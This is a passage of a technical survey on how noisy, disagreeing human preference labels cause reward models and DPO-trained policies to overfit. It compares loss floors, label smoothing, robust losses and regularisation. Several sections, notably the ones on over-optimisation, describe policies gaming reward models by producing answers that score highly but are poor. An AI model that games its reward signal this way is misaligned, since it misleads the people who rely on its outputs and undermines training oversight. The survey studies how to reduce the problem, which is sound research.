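| New data differ from the calibration data | New labels and recalibration | Accuracy on the new data |

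## Reward models trained on disagreeing human judgements

People often disagree about which of two answers is better, so preference data have a high irreducible loss and give a flexible model a lot of noise to memorise. Developers use these data to train reward models. A reward model is a network, usually adapted from a language model, that assigns a single score to an answer given its prompt. These scores guide the training of another language model, called the policy. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

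### The loss on a pair of answers

Under the Bradley–Terry model, an annotator prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), where Δ is A's score minus B's. The loss on a recorded comparison is the two-label cross-entropy between the annotator's choice and this probability. Adding the same number to both scores doesn't change Δ, so it doesn't change the loss.

Suppose 75% of annotators prefer A. The right gap is ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10, and the irreducible loss is 0.562:

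| Gap | Probability given to A | Loss if annotator chose A | Loss if annotator chose B | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1.10 | 0.750 | 0.288 | 1.386 | 0.562 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 2.127 | 0.627 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 5.007 | 1.257 |

A score gap above about 2.4 gives a higher expected loss than scoring both answers equally. Beyond that, each extra unit of gap adds almost 0.25 to the loss, because a quarter of annotators choose B.

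Training data usually contain one judgement per pair, so they record whether one person chose A or B, but not the figure of 75%. In either case, the model can lower the training loss by raising the reward for the recorded choice relative to the other.

### How often annotators disagree

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites average agreement of about 63% between Anthropic researchers and their crowd workers, and 72.6% among OpenAI's labellers. These rates narrow the range of possible values for the irreducible loss but don't determine it. If each of two annotators prefers A with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 63% could arise if p is about 0.755 on every pair, which gives an irreducible loss of 0.557, or if 26% of pairs are perfectly clear and the rest are coin flips, which gives 0.513.

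For 72.6% agreement, the same calculation gives 0.446 and 0.380. The calculation assumes both annotators draw from the same probabilities, which is doubtful for researchers and crowd workers. Even so, all four values are far above the floors of 0.01 to 0.10 that worked well for image data.

Real preference data include both clear pairs and pairs that give little reason to prefer either answer. Wang and colleagues reproduce examples of both from Anthropic's dialogue data. In one pair, one answer refuses to give out a singer's home address and the other supplies an address. In another, both answers ask the user nearly the same question about a running routine.

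### One floor for clear pairs and coin flips

Suppose half the pairs are clear, with an irreducible loss of zero, and half are coin flips, with an irreducible loss of 0.693. The right average loss is 0.347. If a shared per-example floor sits at that level, it holds the recorded choice on every pair near probability 0.707, a gap of 0.88. That is too unsure on the clear pairs and too sure on the coin flips:

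| Model | Expected loss, clear pairs | Expected loss, coin flips | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0 | 0.693 | 0.347 |
| Every recorded choice at 0.707 | 0.347 | 0.787 | 0.567 |
| Every recorded choice at 0.99 | 0.010 | 2.308 | 1.159 |

The shared floor halves the memorising model's loss, but the loss is still well above the best possible average. A model that cannot memorise the coin-flip pairs would correctly give them a probability of 0.5. The floor would still keep the probability for the clear pairs at 0.707, so the policy would earn little more reward for refusing to give the home address than for supplying it.

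Score gaps also add up, so a reward model can't always put every pair exactly on the loss floor, a problem that image labels don't have. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, and the floor is 0.347. To put the first two pairs on the floor, A must lead B by 0.88 and B must lead C by 0.88. A then leads C by 1.76, and the loss on that pair is 0.158, which is below the floor.

The true probabilities have an average loss of exactly 0.347, so ordinary flooding at that level permits them, but it also permits many wrong answers. It could work tolerably if the network learns the clear pairs before it starts to memorise the coin flips. By the time the average loss reaches the floor, the clear pairs would have losses near zero, so the reversed steps would act mostly on the coin flips and push their predicted probabilities back towards 0.5. However, the floor would have to match the share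 of coin flips. If they made up 30% of the pairs instead of 50%, the right level would be 0.208.

#### What held-out floors could add

AdaFlood takes each example's floor from an auxiliary model that did not train on it. A good auxiliary model would give clear choices a probability near 1 and coin flips a probability of 0.5, so their floors would be near 0 and 0.693. If annotators split 75 to 25 on a pair, the floor is 0.288 when the recorded choice is the popular one and 1.386 when it isn't. Both floors lead to the same reward gap of 1.10 in favour of the popular answer.

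A comparison between two responses has only two possible outcomes, so the loss on a pair determines the whole prediction. A main model whose loss equals an uncorrected held-out floor therefore predicts the same probability as the auxiliary model for that pair. Training on that probability as a soft label has the same target and, like label smoothing, corrects the model much more strongly than a floor does on pairs it has memorised. A floor is therefore worth using only if it works better than soft labels from the same auxiliary model.

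All pairs from the same prompt should go in the same fold. When annotators rank four answers to a prompt, they produce six pairs, and each answer appears in three of them. An auxiliary model trained on five of those pairs has effectively been trained on the sixth too.

Held-out floors can't correct a bias that annotators share, such as a preference for longer answers, because the auxiliary model learns it too.

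### Overfitting after the first epoch

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, trained reward models with 125 million, one billion and three billion parameters on prompts and answers from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. To have a known truth to measure against, they replaced the human choices with choices generated from the scores of a six-billion-parameter reward model. The test loss began to rise after one or two epochs. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) had reported that reward models can generally train for only one epoch before this happens.

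Zhu and colleagues explain the effect with three options whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. The data contain a thousand comparisons of option 1 with option 2, but only one of option 1 with option 3. Option 1 wins that comparison with probability 0.73. If it loses, full training raises option 3's learned score above option 1's without limit, because nothing in the data contradicts the result. A policy that follows the learned scores then chooses option 3, whose true score is 0.

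Stopping after one training step avoids this error. If all scores start equal, one step of gradient descent moves each option's score in proportion to its wins minus its losses. Option 1 has about 731 wins and 269 losses against option 2, so its score rises about 460 times as much as that of option 3, which has a single win. Stopping early therefore keeps rarely compared options from getting extreme scores, although the scores may still be far from the true ones.

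A shared per-example floor would limit the size of the error but not change its direction. With the floor at 0.582, the irreducible loss of the well-observed pair, the unlucky comparison would put option 3 ahead of option 1 by only 0.24, but a policy that always takes the highest score would still choose option 3. A held-out floor would do better here, because an auxiliary model that has never seen option 3 compared would give each option a probability of one half. That sets the floor at 0.693, which leaves the two options' scores equal.

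A floor has little effect in one-epoch training because every batch is new to the model, so the training loss behaves like a held-out loss and seldom falls far below the irreducible level. A floor could help only if it let the model learn something from further epochs, or if the same answers recurred in many pairs within the epoch.

### Softening the labels as training proceeds

Zhu and colleagues propose to let the labels change along with the model. Let y be the label on a pair, starting at 1 if the annotator chose A and 0 if the annotator chose B. Each epoch of iterative data smoothing has two steps:

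1. Train the model on the current labels with cross-entropy.
2. Replace each label y by (1 − β)y + βp, where p is the updated model's probability that A is better.

The method uses a β of 0.7 for language models. If the label is 1 and the model gives A a probability of 0.6 after the first epoch, the new label is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. Cross-entropy against a label of 0.72 cannot fall below 0.593, so each pair has a loss floor that changes with its label.

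The method changes both the scores and the labels during training, and its effect depends on which change faster. If many comparisons support the same conclusion, the scores reach the right gap before the labels have changed much, but if few do, the labels move towards 0.5 before the scores have moved, which leaves the model little to memorise. The test loss of the smoothed reward models kept falling until training converged, while ordinary training overfitted.

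The theory behind this result doesn't cover the language-model experiments. The convergence theorem requires the labels to change very little throughout training, but with β = 0.7 the original label keeps only 9% of its weight after two updates. Zhu and colleagues also prove that the process has only one resting point, at which every answer has the same score, so running it for long enough would erase what the model has learned. In practice, they return to the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss after each epoch, so the method still needs early stopping. A variant whose resting point preserves the true gaps between scores overfitted and did worse in preliminary tests.

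### Correcting doubtful labels

Wang and colleagues looked for the doubtful labels instead of softening all of them. They trained ten reward models on the same data in different random orders. For each training pair, they averaged the difference between the two answers' scores across the models. In about 25% of pairs, the answer that the annotator had rejected scored higher on average.

They compared these averages with GPT-4's judgements on a validation set. GPT-4 agreed with the annotator on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the largest average gaps in favour of the recorded choice, 54.4% of pairs with a gap near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the most negative gaps. GPT-4 is also a language model and may share biases with the reward models, so this only partly confirms that the labels were wrong.

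Wang and colleagues then trained a new reward model on each tenth of the data, sorted by average gap. The lowest two tenths produced models that did worse than guessing on the validation set, and reversing the labels made this data useful. The next two tenths produced models that were right about half the time. The tenth with the largest gaps was not the best training set. Its training loss fell quickly to zero while the validation loss rose, because the model learned surface patterns. Soft labels, which impose a minimum on the loss, kept the training loss away from zero and improved accuracy considerably. This is indirect evidence for a floor, although it concerns easy pairs and not noisy ones.

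Reversing labels is appropriate for mistakes but not for genuine disagreement. If 25% of annotators prefer B, reversing their labels makes the data unanimous, and the best-fitting reward gap becomes infinite instead of 1.10. The ten models had also trained on the pairs they were scoring, so they would have memorised some of the bad labels and failed to detect them. Cross-fitting would have avoided this.

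Some developers add a margin to the loss, which trains the model to produce a wider score gap on pairs with a strong preference. This has the opposite effect to a floor. Wang and colleagues found that margins raised accuracy on the original validation labels, but accuracy peaked at around 4,500 steps and then fell. On labels checked by GPT-4, the results fluctuated unless the researchers also corrected or softened the doubtful labels.

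### Constraining the network

A language model becomes a reward model when developers replace its output layer, which predicts words, with a new one that produces a score. The new layer starts with random weights, and training it can damage the features that the network learned from text. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, keep the old output layer next to the new one and train both:

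total loss = (1 − α)·reward loss + α·text-generation loss

In the most stable version, the text-generation loss rewards the network for giving a high probability to the answers annotators chose. The next table compares this with other methods on a model with two billion parameters. The figures are accuracy in per cent on new pairs from the training source and on two other collections, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench:

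| Method | Training pairs | Same source | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 400,000 | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| Label smoothing | 400,000 | 71.5 | 72.1 | 71.2 |
| Ensemble of three | 400,000 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| Hidden-state regularisation | 400,000 | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |
| Ordinary | 40,000 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| Label smoothing | 40,000 | 68.5 | 68.8 | 71.9 |
| Ensemble of three | 40,000 | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
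| Hidden-state regularisation | 40,000 | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |

Hidden-state regularisation helped much more on unfamiliar collections than on new pairs from the training source. This suggests that it helps mainly by preserving general features rather than by stopping the model from memorising noise. Uniform label smoothing, the method here most similar to a shared floor, was no better than ordinary training in five of the six comparisons. With 40,000 training pairs, label smoothing raised a seven-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on another benchmark, RewardBench, from 68.2% to 72.1%, but lowered the smaller model's from 64.5% to 61.1%.

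#### Centring the scores

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, attribute poor performance on new data to the network's internal vectors, which grow larger and more uneven in size as training widens the gaps between scores. They add a penalty of λ times the square of the average score in a batch, where λ is a chosen weight. They tested it by training models of one to eight billion parameters on 51,200 examples labelled by another reward model, whose judgements they treated as the truth.

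Most of the reward models did worse on answers from language models that were not represented in the training data. For one ordinary reward model, the rank correlation with the true scores was 0.705 on new prompts answered by familiar language models, but 0.587 when the language models were new too. The penalised reward models matched the true preferences best in all the tests.

It is less clear why the penalty works. It discourages a general drift of the scores up or down, but it doesn't directly limit the gap between two scores or the confidence of a comparison. Scores of +10 and −10, for example, average zero, so they are not penalised. Hong and colleagues state that the gradient of the penalty is proportional to each answer's own score, but differentiating their formula gives a gradient proportional to the batch average, which is the same for every answer.

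The benefit was also uneven on RM-Bench, a set of pairs sorted by difficulty. With λ = 0.01, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 55.7% on the hard pairs but fell from 88.4% to 81.9% on the easy ones, and overall accuracy barely changed (70.1% and 70.0%). The ordinary model's 47.8% is below chance, so something in the hard pairs was misleading it, and the penalty partly corrected this. *BaseReward* (2025), a study of reward models for images and text, tried a similar penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards opposite values, with weights up to 0.1, but left it out of its default recipe.

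#### A hinge loss as a near relative of a floor

Hong and colleagues tested a baseline that resembles a loss floor more closely than their own method does. It uses the hinge loss, max(0, m − Δ), whose gradient is zero once the gap Δ in favour of the chosen answer reaches m. Training then stops on that pair, as it would if a per-example floor clipped the Bradley–Terry loss at ln(1 + e^(−m)), which is 0.313 for m = 1. Below m, unlike the clipped loss, the hinge loss has a gradient with respect to Δ of the same size for every pair.

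The hinge sometimes beat ordinary training on answers from unfamiliar models, but the centring penalty did better than the hinge. Training with a loss designed to widen the gaps gave lower accuracy than ordinary training throughout. These results support the idea that unlimited gaps do harm, though a shared stopping point helped only in some settings.

### Scores that carry their own uncertainty

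Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, have the network output a mean and a standard deviation for each answer instead of a single score. The probability that answer A beats answer B is the average of 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z, A's score minus B's, follows a normal distribution. The mean of z is A's mean minus B's, and its variance is the sum of the two variances.

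Preference labels alone don't fully separate the mean from the spread. A 75% preference fits a gap of 1.10 between the means with no spread, or a gap of 2 with a combined standard deviation of about 2.4. The method also doesn't put a floor under the training loss, since a model that memorises a single label can still lower its loss by widening the gap and shrinking the spread.

The next table shows losses on four parts of RewardBench. The Bayesian ensemble, an earlier method by Yan and colleagues (2024), gives one network several output layers and uses the variance among their outputs to measure confidence.

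| Part of RewardBench | Ordinary | Ensemble of five | Bayesian ensemble | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.180 | 0.168 | 0.268 | 0.151 |
| Hard chat | 1.040 | 1.028 | 1.119 | 1.020 |
| Safety | 0.519 | 0.473 | 0.566 | 0.507 |
| Reasoning | 0.383 | 0.358 | 0.439 | 0.354 |

The probabilistic model did slightly better than ordinary training everywhere, while the Bayesian ensemble did worse everywhere. On hard chat, all four methods had a loss well above 0.693, the loss of a model that gives every pair a probability of 0.5. Even the methods that model uncertainty explicitly made confident errors there.

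The uncertainty estimates did respond to noise. Sun and colleagues measure the uncertainty of an answer by how much its score distribution overlaps with those of other answers. When they reversed a growing share of the training labels, average uncertainty rose until about half were reversed and then fell. This fall is expected, because consistently reversed preferences are as predictable as the original ones. On mathematical, legal, Chinese and Japanese text, uncertainty was 48% to 110% higher than on familiar chat data.

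### From overfitting to over-optimisation

A reward model overfits when it does worse on new pairs from the same source than on its training pairs. Over-optimisation comes later, when the policy learns to produce answers that score highly but are not good. These answers may be unlike anything in the preference data, so a reward model that predicts new comparisons well can still misjudge them. Hong and colleagues blur this distinction by also using "over-optimization" for the reward model's loss of accuracy on unfamiliar data.

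Developers usually restrain the policy with a penalty on its KL divergence from the model it started as. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes this as the most popular form of regularisation in RLHF, with many other forms used in one generation of models and gone by the next. If the penalty has weight η and the reward gap between A and B is Δ, the ideal policy multiplies the original odds of choosing A over B by e^(Δ/η). With η = 1, the right gap of 1.10 triples the odds, and a gap of 5 multiplies them by 148.

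An overconfident reward model therefore acts like a weaker KL penalty. If all the gaps between scores are too wide by the same factor, raising η by that factor restores the intended policy. The scale has no effect in best-of-n sampling, where the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. A floor that only shrank all the scores by the same factor would do nothing that developers can't already do by tuning η. To reduce over-optimisation further, it would have to change which answers the reward model ranks highest, or correct some gaps more than others.

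Ranking errors matter when a reward model is used to choose between answers. Yang and colleagues trained reward models on 20,000 pairs labelled by a stronger "gold" reward model, then used them to choose among up to 405 answers per prompt. As the number of answers grew, the chosen answers' scores from some of the ordinary reward models kept rising, while their gold scores levelled off or fell. With a seven-billion-parameter reward model, the average gold score was about 1.5 with hidden-state regularisation, compared with 0.5 with ordinary training. Temperature scaling could not have produced this gain, because it never changes the ranking of the answers.

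#### Does less overfitting mean less over-optimisation?

The most direct evidence that label noise can worsen over-optimisation comes from an experiment by Yang and colleagues, who randomly reversed 25% of the training labels. Over-optimisation became more severe for most reward models, both in best-of-n sampling and in reinforcement learning. With hidden-state regularisation, the gold score still peaked above 1.0 and did not fall much afterwards. The test doesn't show how much of the damage came from memorising the noise, because reversed labels also leave the model with less information to learn from.

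In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, iterative data smoothing reduced both problems. With an ordinary reward model, the policy's true reward fell after a few thousand steps, whereas with a smoothed one it kept growing. For both methods they chose the reward model with the lowest validation loss, so early stopping had already limited the ordinary model's overfitting, yet the policy still over-optimised against it. On a set of text summaries, the two reward models had similar test loss and accuracy, but the policies trained with them differed clearly. Test loss therefore doesn't reliably predict how well a reward model will withstand optimisation.

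Other remedies show a similar pattern:

- Wang and colleagues trained policies with no KL penalty. Those guided by reward models with corrected or softened labels drifted steadily from the starting model, while the others drifted rapidly and erratically late in training. GPT-4 rated the answers to harmful prompts as much better, but the gain on ordinary requests was smaller.
- In a test by Hong and colleagues, the gold score stopped improving halfway through training with an ordinary reward model but continued to rise with a centred one. When they repeated the method with eight-billion-parameter reward models, the policy's answers became 40% shorter while its win rate on a standard benchmark rose by 7%.
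- Sun and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the uncertainty from each score during training. The true reward began to fall at around 3,000 steps, compared with 1,500 for an ordinary reward model and for the Bayesian ensemble.

These experiments measure "true" quality with another reward model or with GPT-4. Sun and colleagues, for example, trained their judge on the other half of the same preference data. If annotators in both halves overrate long or flattering answers, the judge will too, and the experiment won't detect that kind of over-optimisation. Zhu and colleagues analyse the variance in human preferences and acknowledge that bias may also contribute to both problems.

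Changing how the policy is trained can also reduce over-optimisation, even if the reward model stays the same. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests whether gradient regularisation of the policy can replace the KL penalty, using models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Strong regularisation could partly make up for a weak reward model by keeping the policy where that model was more accurate. With the strongest reward model, resetting the reference model during training worked slightly better. Flooding also tends to reduce gradients, but this experiment explicitly regularised the policy's gradients, so it isn't evidence for flooding a reward model.

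Reducing overfitting is therefore likely to reduce over-optimisation when noise causes the ranking errors. It won't be enough when annotators share a bias or when the policy moves far from the training data.

### An experiment that would test a floor

Nobody appears to have published a test of flooding, iFlood or AdaFlood on a reward model. The hinge loss and soft labels are the closest substitutes, but neither reverses the gradient. A decisive experiment would not need large models, since Zhu and colleagues reproduced both problems in reward models with 125 million to three billion parameters.

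The experiment would label pairs of answers at random, using the Bradley–Terry probabilities from a gold reward model. The pairs would range from nearly certain to close to coin flips. Because the probabilities are known, the irreducible loss is also known for every pair. A second version would use pairs with at least ten human judgements each, with one judgement for training and the rest for estimating the true split. A third version would add a bonus for length to the gold scores before drawing the labels. A floor should not help against that bias, so an apparent benefit would point to a flaw in the experiment.

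**Reward models.** Train for one epoch and for about five, because a floor can hardly act in the first. Compare these methods with equal tuning budgets and several random seeds:

1. Ordinary training, stopped at the lowest validation loss and then temperature-scaled
2. Flooding, with floors from zero up to the irreducible loss
3. A shared per-example floor
4. Held-out floors, with folds split by prompt
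5. Soft labels from the same held-out models
6. Iterative data smoothing

A useful test would measure the loss separately on clear and uncertain pairs, along with how well each model ranks new answers. The comparison between held-out floors and soft labels matters most for AdaFlood, because the two have the same target. If soft labels do as well as the floors, reversing the gradient adds no benefit.

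**Policies.** The experiment would use each reward model for best-of-n sampling, where the scale of the scores has no effect, and for reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning, it would rescale the scores so that the typical gap between them is the same for every reward model, then compare the policies' gold scores at equal KL divergence. Otherwise, a floor could appear to prevent over-optimisation only because smaller scores made the policy change more slowly.

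If the floor lowers the loss on new pairs but leaves the gold scores unchanged, it has corrected the reward model's confidence without making the model more useful for training the policy. If the gold score peaks higher, or stays high at a greater KL divergence, than with early stopping and temperature scaling, the floor has improved the ranking of answers and the extra tuning is worthwhile.

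## Training a language model directly on preferences

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy on pairs of answers. This removes the stage at which developers could stop a reward model early or rescale its scores, so the policy can memorise a disputed judgement directly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes preference training as largely a matter of style and of subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Annotators are likely to disagree about these.

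### From a reward gap to a change in the policy

RLHF trains a policy π to maximise the average reward minus β times its KL divergence from the starting model, π_ref, where β is the penalty weight that the previous section called η. For a given reward r, the best policy is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, avoid this by solving the formula for the reward:

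r(x, y) = β ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z(x)

Both answers have the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels from the gap between their rewards. Let h be the change since the start of training in the log-odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one:

h = ln(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − ln(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))

The reward gap is then the margin m = βh. The DPO loss is −ln p, where p = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). This is the Bradley–Terry loss with the policy's own probabilities in place of a reward model's scores.

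Training starts with m = 0 and a loss of 0.693 on every pair. Each step pushes the log-probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected one down, with a strength proportional to 1 − p. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the language model degenerate. Because the loss depends only on the difference, it can fall even while both answers become less probable, as long as the log-probability of the rejected one falls more.

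### Why one recorded winner rewards an ever larger margin

If 75% of annotators prefer answer A and the data contain many judgements of the pair, the best margin is the reward gap of 1.10 from the previous section. β determines how far the policy moves to reach that margin. The odds of A triple when β is 1 and rise ninefold when β is 0.5.

When a pair of answers has been judged only once, the recorded winner has won every time, and the loss −ln p keeps falling as the margin m grows. The best margin is infinite, so the ideal policy gives the losing answer a probability of zero, however heavily β penalizes leaving the starting model. In practice training stops before that, but β no longer determines which policy it approaches.

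Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, trace the problem to the log-odds scale. Raising a preference from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.41 to the reward gap, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.31. A few extra judgements don't reliably help, because even if only 80% of annotators prefer A, three judgements will all favour A about half the time.

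Ordinary RLHF has the same weakness in theory. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that it does better in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which therefore underfits. The gaps between its scores stay finite, so the KL penalty can still keep the policy close to the reference model. Early stopping can also regularise DPO, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues look for a loss that is minimised at a finite margin.

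### A finite target: identity preference optimisation

Their method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the log-odds with the preference probability itself. An answer's reward is its average chance of beating another answer from the policy that generated the data. Since no chance exceeds 1, reward gaps can't exceed 1 either, and the KL penalty keeps its force. The loss on a recorded pair is

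(m − 1/2)²

The loss is lowest at m = 1/2, or h = 1/(2β). Each comparison is counted in both orders, with a target of 1 when the winner comes first and 0 when the loser does. This gives the sum (m − 1)² + m², which is smallest when the margin m is 1/2.

IPO can also balance pairs whose target margins conflict because margins add up. Suppose A beats B and C, and B beats C. Margins of 1/2 between A and B and between B and C would force a margin of 1 between A and C. Minimizing IPO's squared loss instead gives margins of 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3. These are the differences between the answers' average win rates of 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6, counting a draw of an answer against itself as half a win. A shared per-example floor doesn't balance the pairs this way, and its steps keep reversing on pairs that can't all meet it.

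When many annotators judge the same pair, IPO's best margin is the share who prefer A, minus one half, which is 0.25 if 75% prefer A and zero if they split evenly. With only one judgement per pair, the best margin is 1/2 for every pair, whether or not the answer was obvious. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues compared IPO with DPO on simple bandit problems, which involve choosing among a fixed set of options, so their tests provide little evidence about large language models.

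### Smoothing the labels or correcting for flips

Two other remedies start from a flip rate ε, the probability that the recorded preference is the reverse of the true one. If L(m) is the DPO loss for the recorded order, L(−m) is the loss for the opposite order. The two objectives are

conservative DPO: (1 − ε)·L(m) + ε·L(−m)

robust DPO: [(1 − ε)·L(m) − ε·L(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

Eric Mitchell proposed conservative DPO, which is label smoothing for preference pairs, in a 2023 note. Wang and colleagues used the same loss for the soft labels in their reward models. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan introduced the robust version of DPO in *Provably Robust DPO* (2024).

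With a 10% flip rate, the conservative loss is 0.9·L(m) + 0.1·L(−m). It is lowest when p = 0.9, which means m = ln 9 = 2.20. The change in log-odds is h = 2.20/β, so if β is 0.1, the policy multiplies the odds of the chosen answer by about 3.5 billion. Small changes per token can produce this large change in odds, because an answer's probability is a product over all its tokens. If the whole change came from one answer of 200 tokens, it would average 0.11 nats per token.

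The robust loss at the same flip rate is 1.125·L(m) − 0.125·L(−m). Its average over possible flips equals the DPO loss on the true label, because the subtracted term cancels the contribution of the flipped labels. For a single pair, however, the loss has no finite optimum. As the margin m grows, the first term shrinks to zero while the second keeps lowering the total by about 0.125 per unit.

The robust loss can therefore fall below zero, even though it estimates a loss that can't. Researchers in positive-unlabelled learning invented gradient reversal for this situation, so a non-negative correction like Kiryo and colleagues' would be a natural safeguard. Chowdhury and colleagues prove error bounds for robust DPO, but they assume that the network's outputs and parameters are bounded, which rules out infinite margins.

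The next table shows one pair with a 10% flip rate. In the last column, 80% of annotators truly prefer A, so the correct log-odds margin is 1.39. Flips reduce A's share of the recorded judgements to 74%.

| Method | Best margin m, one recorded winner | Best margin m, many judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | none (infinite) | 1.05 |
| IPO | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Conservative DPO | 2.20 | 0.81 |
| Robust DPO | none (infinite) | 1.39 |

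Robust DPO recovers the true preference when there are many judgements. Conservative DPO ends up further from it than ordinary DPO does, because the flips have already moved the recorded shares towards 50% and smoothing moves them further. IPO measures margins on its own scale, where the margin without flips would be 0.30. Conservative DPO and IPO therefore protect better against memorising single labels, while robust DPO is better when the model has to combine evidence from many similar pairs.

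### A stable target and a reversed step

A per-example floor of −ln 0.9 = 0.105 has the same target as conservative DPO with a 10% flip rate. The two approach it differently. The table shows the push on the margin of one pair, with positive numbers widening it:

| p | Margin m | Ordinary DPO | Floor of 0.105 | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | +0.500 | +0.500 | +0.400 | +0.625 | +1.0 |
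| 0.9 | 2.20 | +0.100 | 0 | 0 | +0.225 | −3.4 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | +0.010 | −0.010 | −0.090 | +0.135 | −8.2 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | +0.001 | −0.001 | −0.099 | +0.126 | −12.8 |

Like ordinary label smoothing, conservative DPO approaches its target smoothly and pushes the margin on memorised pairs back down much harder than the floor does. IPO's downward push keeps growing with the margin, while robust DPO never pushes the margin down.

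Ordinary flooding reverses the step when the batch's average loss falls below the floor, including on any pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly. A pair with p = 0.3 then gets a push of −0.7, which makes the rejected answer even more likely relative to the chosen one. Conservative DPO and IPO reverse the push on a pair only after that pair has passed its target.

Like a shared floor, a stable target limits the size of a margin but not its direction. If the wrong answer was recorded as the winner, conservative DPO can settle at a margin of 2.20 in that answer's favour.

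### Tests with flipped and original labels

Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2-large, a small language model, to complete film reviews positively. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, then flipped each preference with 40% probability. They trained on 10,000 pairs for 1,000 steps, using 16 pairs per step.

| Method | Mean reward after 1,000 steps |
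|---|---|
| DPO on clean labels | 0.99 |
| DPO | 0.88 |
| Hinge loss | 0.90 |
| IPO | 0.82 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.83 |
| Robust DPO | 0.99 |

The hinge loss, which here stops widening the margin at 1, did not give much protection, and neither did the finite targets of IPO and conservative DPO. But 16,000 pairs made only 1.6 passes through the data, so the policy had little chance to memorise individual labels, which is the problem finite margins address. At a 40% flip rate, conservative DPO's target is also just 0.41, which keeps the policy near its starting point.

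The same rate suits robust DPO. It pushes every recorded winner up with a weight between 2 and 3, whatever the current margin, so the more numerous correct labels outweigh the flipped ones wherever the model treats pairs alike. But the theory implies that robust DPO needs about 1.6 times as many pairs as DPO on clean labels when 10% of the labels are flipped, and 25 times as many when 40% are.

Smoothing did help when Chowdhury and colleagues trained a separate reward model on the flipped pairs and then a policy on its scores. The mean reward was 0.78 with ordinary training, 0.87 with the conservative loss and 0.94 with the robust one.

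They also used Anthropic's dialogue data with its original labels, and had other language models judge the answers. Compared with the starting model, DPO improved the win rate of GPT-2-large by 22.2%, conservative DPO by 18.3% and robust DPO by 24.3%. For Llama-2-7b, the gains were 45.8%, 39.2% and 51.2%, respectively.

These data contain natural human disagreement, but Chowdhury and colleagues don't report results separately for disputed pairs. They also picked ε = 0.1 because it worked best for robust DPO, then used the same value for conservative DPO. A separate search for conservative DPO might have narrowed the gap.

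### Flip rates that depend on the pair

A single flip rate assumes that annotators are equally likely to err on every pair. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, let the rate vary. In their noise model, an annotator first forms a preference according to Bradley–Terry, and an outside influence such as distraction then reverses the label of pair i with probability ε_i. Their method, flipping-aware DPO, minimises

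−ln((1 − ε_i)·p + ε_i·(1 − p))

A small logistic model estimates ε_i from the lengths of the two answers, their probabilities under the policy and the policy's reward gap. After a warm-up with ordinary DPO, training alternates between this flip model and the policy.

If ε_i is below 0.5, the loss can't fall below −ln(1 − ε_i), the same floor that Xie and colleagues derived for wrong labels. Here the floor doesn't limit the margin, because the loss reaches it only when p reaches 1. The method instead reduces the influence of some labels. At ε_i = 0.5 the pair has no influence, and above 0.5 the gradient reverses, so training favours the answer that the annotator rejected.

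For their experiments, Xu and colleagues created a random logistic model of the pair's features and flipped every pair to which it gave a flip probability of at least 0.8. They trained Pythia-1B, a language model with one billion parameters, for one epoch on each of two preference collections, UltraFeedback and HH_Golden. Accuracy is the share of test pairs ranked correctly, and the win rate compares the trained policy's answers with those of the starting model. All figures are in per cent:

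| Method | UltraFeedback, no flips: accuracy / win rate | UltraFeedback, 40% flips | HH_Golden, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2 / 67.0 | 51.9 / 64.4 | 58.6 / 26.9 |
| Conservative DPO | 67.2 / 66.7 | 53.9 / 67.1 | 60.9 / 49.1 |
| Robust DPO | 70.1 / 65.6 | 47.7 / 57.8 | 56.8 / 54.1 |
| Flipping-aware DPO | 73.1 / 66.9 | 70.8 / 69.8 | 98.8 / 78.6 |

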